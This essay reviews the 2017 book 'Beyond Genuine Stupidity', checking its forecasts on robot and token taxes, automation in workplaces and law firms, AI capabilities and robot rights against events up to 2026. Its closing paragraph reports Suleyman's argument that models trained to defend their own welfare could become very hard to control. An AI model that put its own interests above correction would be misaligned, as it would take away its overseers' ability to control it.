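The idea came back with the AI boom. Lee Jae Myung, now South Korea's president, called in 2024 for a charge on AI and robots, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3 per cent "token tax" on AI companies' revenue. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process. In August 2026 the economist Raghuram Rajan proposed taxing the tokens a firm uses and giving tax credits to firms that retrain and keep their staff (Business Today, 2026). His proposal is close to what Talwar and his colleagues had in mind, but it taxes tokens, which are easier to count than robots.

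That month Lee Hae-min, a South Korean opposition legislator, introduced a bill to charge firms that replace people with AI (Edaily, *AI로 사람 대신하면 ‘분담금’ 낸다…이해민, AI 전환 법안 발의*, 2026). In September the ruling party's think tank called for discussion of a robot tax (Edaily, *민주연구원, AI 고용불안에 “로봇세 도입 논의 시작해야*, 2026). Meanwhile the government planned to use revenue from ordinary taxes on chipmakers' record profits to fund infrastructure and help for young people, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to use AI tax windfall to fund public projects*.

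### Four scenarios and some dated forecasts

Talwar set out four ways in which things might go:

- In "The New Boom", firms keep most of their staff for better work, new industries hire quickly, and nobody needs a robot tax.
- In "Constant Transition", governments react slowly, then support displaced workers with basic incomes and robot taxes for some years until new kinds of job appear.
- In "Government Takes Control", unemployment soars and the first robot taxes fail, so governments take ownership of AI inventions, license them to companies and share the royalties with citizens.
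- In "Wild Frontiers", firms cut jobs, tax revenue collapses, and governments withdraw benefits and services from much of the population.

So far the job market looks most like the first scenario, but without the boom. The second scenario had three stages of about five years each, which would put basic incomes and robot taxes in the mid-2020s, but they have not come.

*Beyond Genuine Stupidity* has a mixed record on robot taxes. In October 2017 it predicted that no government was likely to introduce one within two to five years. That was right, unless South Korea's cut to a tax credit counts, which reduced a subsidy and had no link to the costs of unemployment. The book also said that such taxes could be "commonplace in many industrial nations" by 2030. That forecast will probably fail, since no country appears to have one with three years left. The guess that South Korea would be among the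 first still looks good.

The mental health forecast was due to come true between 2019 and 2021. The World Health Organization estimated that anxiety and depression rose by about a quarter worldwide in 2020. The cause was the pandemic rather than job losses from automation, but extra therapists trained in 2017 would still have been useful.

*Beyond Genuine Stupidity* also reported an expectation that most new jobs would need a degree within a decade, or by about 2027. The accuracy of that forecast may depend on whether "new jobs" means additional posts or all vacancies, since shops, restaurants and care homes are always replacing staff who leave. If AI affects junior office work first, as the Stanford results suggest, a government that followed the accompanying advice and sent more young people to university in 2017 may have prepared some of them for the jobs most at risk.

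## Workplaces, professions and life with intelligent machines

In his article for TrainingZone, Talwar assumes that many employers will automate jobs, and he mostly discusses how to do so without wrecking the company. He wants the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the heads of business units to be responsible for the decision. An IT department can install a chatbot, but deciding whether customers should ever speak to a person again is part of deciding what sort of company to run.

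Executives have to learn enough about AI to make good decisions about it. Talwar recommends that they learn from conferences, trade associations, firms that have already tried AI, science graduates on internships, and the companies that sell it. Those companies are poor teachers for someone who cannot yet tell a good product from a bad one, so the IT department should probably stay involved.

The main choice is how deeply to automate. A firm can hand over a single task or a whole department, such as customer service in Talwar's example. The Swedish payments company Klarna tried something close to this, and said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again, though it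 kept the assistant.

Talwar also warns that firms which use similar AI only to cut costs will end up alike. Suppose two insurers each spend £100 on handling a claim, and the same software reduces this to £60 for both. If they compete on price, customers get most of the saving and neither insurer gains on the other. But a third insurer that still spent £100 would be in trouble, so firms still have to cut costs, though Talwar gives them a good reason to do more as well.

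He thinks that digital projects usually fail because firms neglect their staff, but offers no evidence. A senior manager whose job changes drastically for the first time may need emotional support as well as retraining. Human resources, or a new "Department of Humanity", would also train people in empathy, creativity and communication. *Organizations will need AI and robot relations departments*, from the American think tank Brookings, proposes a similar department to manage how staff get on with AI assistants and robots. Without a say in which jobs were cut, either department would do little for displaced workers beyond comforting them.

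### What employers owe the people they replace

Talwar argues that firms should treat displaced staff well partly out of self-interest, since a firm that treats them badly may lose its reputation and its customers. That reason only applies to staff whose treatment customers hear about. His ethical reason applies more widely. People's sense of their worth, their place in society and their legacy often depends on their work, so an employer who takes away their job can damage that sense as well as their income.

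Good evidence supports this. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, pooled hundreds of studies and found psychological problems in 34 per cent of unemployed people, against 16 per cent of people in work. Some of that gap could come from lost income, or from people losing their jobs because they were already ill. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated the effect of work from that of money by randomly giving some people in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh paid work and others the same money for no work. The work improved well-being much more than the money alone did, although refugees with little else to do are an extreme case.

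In *Changing Identity*, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed long-term unemployed Germans into retirement and found that they became more satisfied with their lives, even though they still had no work. Retirement is more respectable than unemployment, so much of the harm of unemployment seems to come from failing to do what other people expect. Talwar's claim may therefore be weaker in a society that no longer expects adults to work, though that doesn't help someone who loses her job in 2026.

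The identity argument applies equally to people who lose their jobs because sales have fallen. Automation differs because the employer may profit from it, partly by no longer paying those workers' wages. Such a firm can afford to fund retraining and has a fairly strong duty to do so. It is harder to argue that a small firm has this duty if it automates to stay open.

### Law firms in 2020

The authors put dates on many of their predictions for lawyers. Talwar told a conference of legal technologists in November 2016 that firms should worry less about their internal systems and more about the legal problems new technology would cause their clients, according to Legal IT Insider's *Focus on new AI opportunities not internal IT, Rohit Talwar tells ILTA*. He expected plenty of work because he thought the world economy would grow to $120 trillion within a decade. This was a good forecast, since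 the International Monetary Fund put world output at about $117 trillion in 2025, though much of the increase was inflation. Talwar and Whittington also predicted that over half of that output would come from young firms and from companies and industries that did not yet exist, which was far too high.

In the same article, from April 2017, they expected AI to spread through law firms' core processes within three years, with clear evidence that it was replacing lawyers. The book's chapter "A Day in the Life of a Legal Project Manager: June 1st, 2020" is dated just after that deadline. Legal project managers plan and budget a case or deal and keep it on schedule. Clifford Chance (2020), one of the largest London firms, reported in February that law firms could not find enough project managers to meet their clients' demand. It used templates to help fill the gap, but it relied largely on more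 people, training lawyers to manage their own matters and setting up a new team of analysts in Delhi. By 1 June many of them were working from home because of the pandemic.

Talwar and Whittington also thought that by 2022 AI might reach near-human intelligence in particular fields and complete up to half of routine legal tasks with no human involved. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in March 2023, about a year later than they had suggested. Automation of routine legal work was much further behind. Steve Hasker, chief executive of Thomson Reuters, wrote in Fortune's *How AI will change law firms* (2025) that law firms had still not widely adopted generative AI. His company sells legal software, so he had a reason to overstate adoption.

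The two legal products that Talwar and Whittington admired most did badly. Ross Intelligence, a research tool, closed in early 2021 after Thomson Reuters sued it for copying material to train its software. DoNotPay, a chatbot for challenging parking tickets, agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 to the US Federal Trade Commission. The regulator said the company had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human one.

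### The law firms of 2025

The imaginary award winners in the SCL article are a varied lot:

- Hothouse Lawyers has no junior posts, because AI does the work. The average lawyer is 60, and the firm pays a transfer fee to whoever trained the people it hires.
- Jónsdóttir & Jónsson helped Iceland to replace its government with "algocracy", or law by algorithm, under which cars fine their own drivers.
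- Ether Law sells contracts that software negotiates and carries out, with no human involved in over 90 per cent of cases.
- ALF, the "Anti-Law Firm", has fewer than ten senior lawyers, who advise an army of chatbots.
- Fähig is an app that connects 50 million customers with lawyers.
- My AIAttorneys gathers its evidence by watching its own clients at all hours, partly through devices implanted in their bodies.
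- Mann, Mann and McMann employs five human lawyers in Mayfair, forbids text messages and charges about three times what its closest competitors do.

These stories shouldn't be judged on whether their predictions come true, so it hardly matters that Iceland's Pirate Party, which oversees the revolution in one of them, lost all its seats in parliament in November 2024. Hothouse is the story still worth reading for lawyers. If AI does the work that juniors used to learn from, somebody still has to train the next generation of senior lawyers. The solution in Hothouse is to hire from firms that still take juniors, which stops working once every firm does the same.

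The figures for 2025 showed no sign of that problem. The National Association for Law Placement reported that about 93 per cent of American law graduates from 2024 had found work, a record. Large firms had more demand and revenue in 2025 than the year before, according to MLex's *Modern Lawyer*. In the SCL story, hiring freezes came in the early 2020s.

The nearest thing to ALF is probably Paralex.ai, which Stephen Candelmo founded after 29 years as a lawyer. He planned to automate legal work for small businesses, have a lawyer check it, and charge a tenth of the usual price. Thomson Reuters' *AI-first law firm* describes how this turned out to be more complicated. The pricing alone is difficult, because if a contract used to take a lawyer ten hours and checking the AI's draft takes two, the labour falls by 80 per cent but the price falls by 90, and the firm earns half as much for each hour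 of a lawyer's time.

Lawyers can't easily skip checking AI's work, because they are responsible for what they file. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The State Bar of California has issued guidelines requiring lawyers to affirm AI-generated citations, according to *The Rise of AI in Legal Practice*.

By mid-2025, most firms had AI, but many of their lawyers barely used it. Ken Crutchfield told Wolters Kluwer (2025), another seller of legal software, that some firms had a core group of keen users and a lot of others were "just kind of touching it". The State Bar of Michigan published an article criticizing the profession for using AI to streamline existing work instead of rethinking the practice of law.

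Some lawyers still expect a future like the one in the book. In *An Unrestrained, Bright-Eyed View Of Legal AI's Future*, Itami (2025) calls it "inevitable" that society will spend less on human lawyers "by orders of magnitude", while the human advice that remains becomes much more valuable. Talwar and Whittington put the legal industry at $650 billion, which a cut of two orders of magnitude would reduce to $6.5 billion. Itami admits that his article is not balanced, and the revenue figures for 2025 suggest the opposite. However, those figures cover a year when many lawyers hardly used AI, and today's models are much better.

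### IT, hospitals, cars and daily life

The book sets out a series of assignments for IT professionals from 2019 to 2025, which Levy describes in his review. It predicts that in 2021 the top-down hierarchy of senior executives will start to break up, leaders will emerge from anywhere in the organisation, and staff outside the IT department will become IT experts. It also predicts that teaching AI systems will become a skill in its own right. The hierarchy of senior executives is still in place, but the forecast about teaching AI was a good one, since AI developers now pay lawyers, doctors and programmers to write and grade examples for their models.

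Talwar and Whittington discuss other industries in their *Lawyer Monthly* article mainly to show lawyers where new work might come from. They expected AI to make diagnoses, choose treatments and allow "doctorless hospitals" within five to ten years, by 2027 at the latest, but hospitals still have doctors. They also asked who would be liable when a driverless vehicle crashed, and listed the owner, the manufacturer, the software developer and the supplier of the training data. They were right to ask this early. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the company behind the driving system responsible for how the car drives, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for it. The government has yet to bring the scheme fully into force.

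Talwar's *How AI will change our daily life* lists nine changes for readers who work in human resources. Software might detect stress from people's speech and typing, and lock their phones until they have meditated or gone for a walk. Employers might scan social media to predict who will call in sick after a party. People could become legally unable to avoid constant feedback on their personal growth, and having no goals "might indicate antisocial tendencies".

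Talwar describes most of this cheerfully, which is odd, because several of the nine would be frightening if a bad employer or government used them. He hardly discusses whether people could refuse. Legislators have been more cautious, and since February 2025 the European Union has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

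AI has begun to settle routine disputes on a small scale, as Talwar suggested it could. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing each decision. Talwar also had divorces and employment tribunals in mind. He thought judges in such cases largely apply standard formulae, though many divorced parents would disagree.

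### Problem solving and creativity

The book also has a chapter called "Living with the Enemy – Staying Human in the Era of Superintelligent Machines". Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. In the introduction (on Perlego), Talwar and Romero report a belief that AI could either unleash human potential or lead to "the effective end of life on the planet".

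Talwar was more definite in TrainingZone, where he wrote that it would be "some time" before AI could outperform people in problem solving, creativity, negotiation, collaborative design, conflict resolution and crisis response. He gave no date, so the claim is hard to refute, but employers were supposed to use it to decide what to automate.

In problem solving, people's advantage over machines is running out or has already gone. METR measures AI systems by their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks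 with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Succeeding half the time would still be poor for an employee, unless somebody could easily check the work.

Mathematics is a better test of creativity, because the obvious ideas have already failed on a famous open problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If every agent ran throughout, that is roughly a century of work for a single agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after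 hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the agents deserve less credit for the idea, though they still did a great deal of difficult mathematics.

AI did less well at ordinary office research. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. Agents can try thousands of approaches to a proof and discard the failures because a proof can be checked automatically, but there is no automatic check for whether a report has found the interesting point. Talwar's list holds up best where there is no such check. None of these tests covers negotiation, conflict resolution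 or crisis response.

Employers have changed more slowly than AI models have. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent.

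This may lend some support to Talwar's warning to executives that technology projects fail when firms neglect the people who have to use them. The profit figure also fits his warning about firms becoming alike, because when competitors make the same savings, the benefit tends to go to customers. But there are more ordinary explanations. Many employees have jobs that involve little text or code, and firms take years to change their procedures for any new technology.

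### Rights for robots

Levy quotes the book as saying that employers with mixed workforces will have to consider "not just the rights and protections of people, but also robots". Most managers probably found this whimsical in 2017. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) that Anthropic had announced a ban that month on sustained and needless cruelty towards its AI models. The ban covers only extreme cases and looks like a precaution, since the company says it is highly uncertain whether the models have moral status.

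Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026), he calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control. This is a serious objection to training models to defend their own interests, but a weaker objection to a rule for users, which a company could enforce without teaching the model anything about its welfare.
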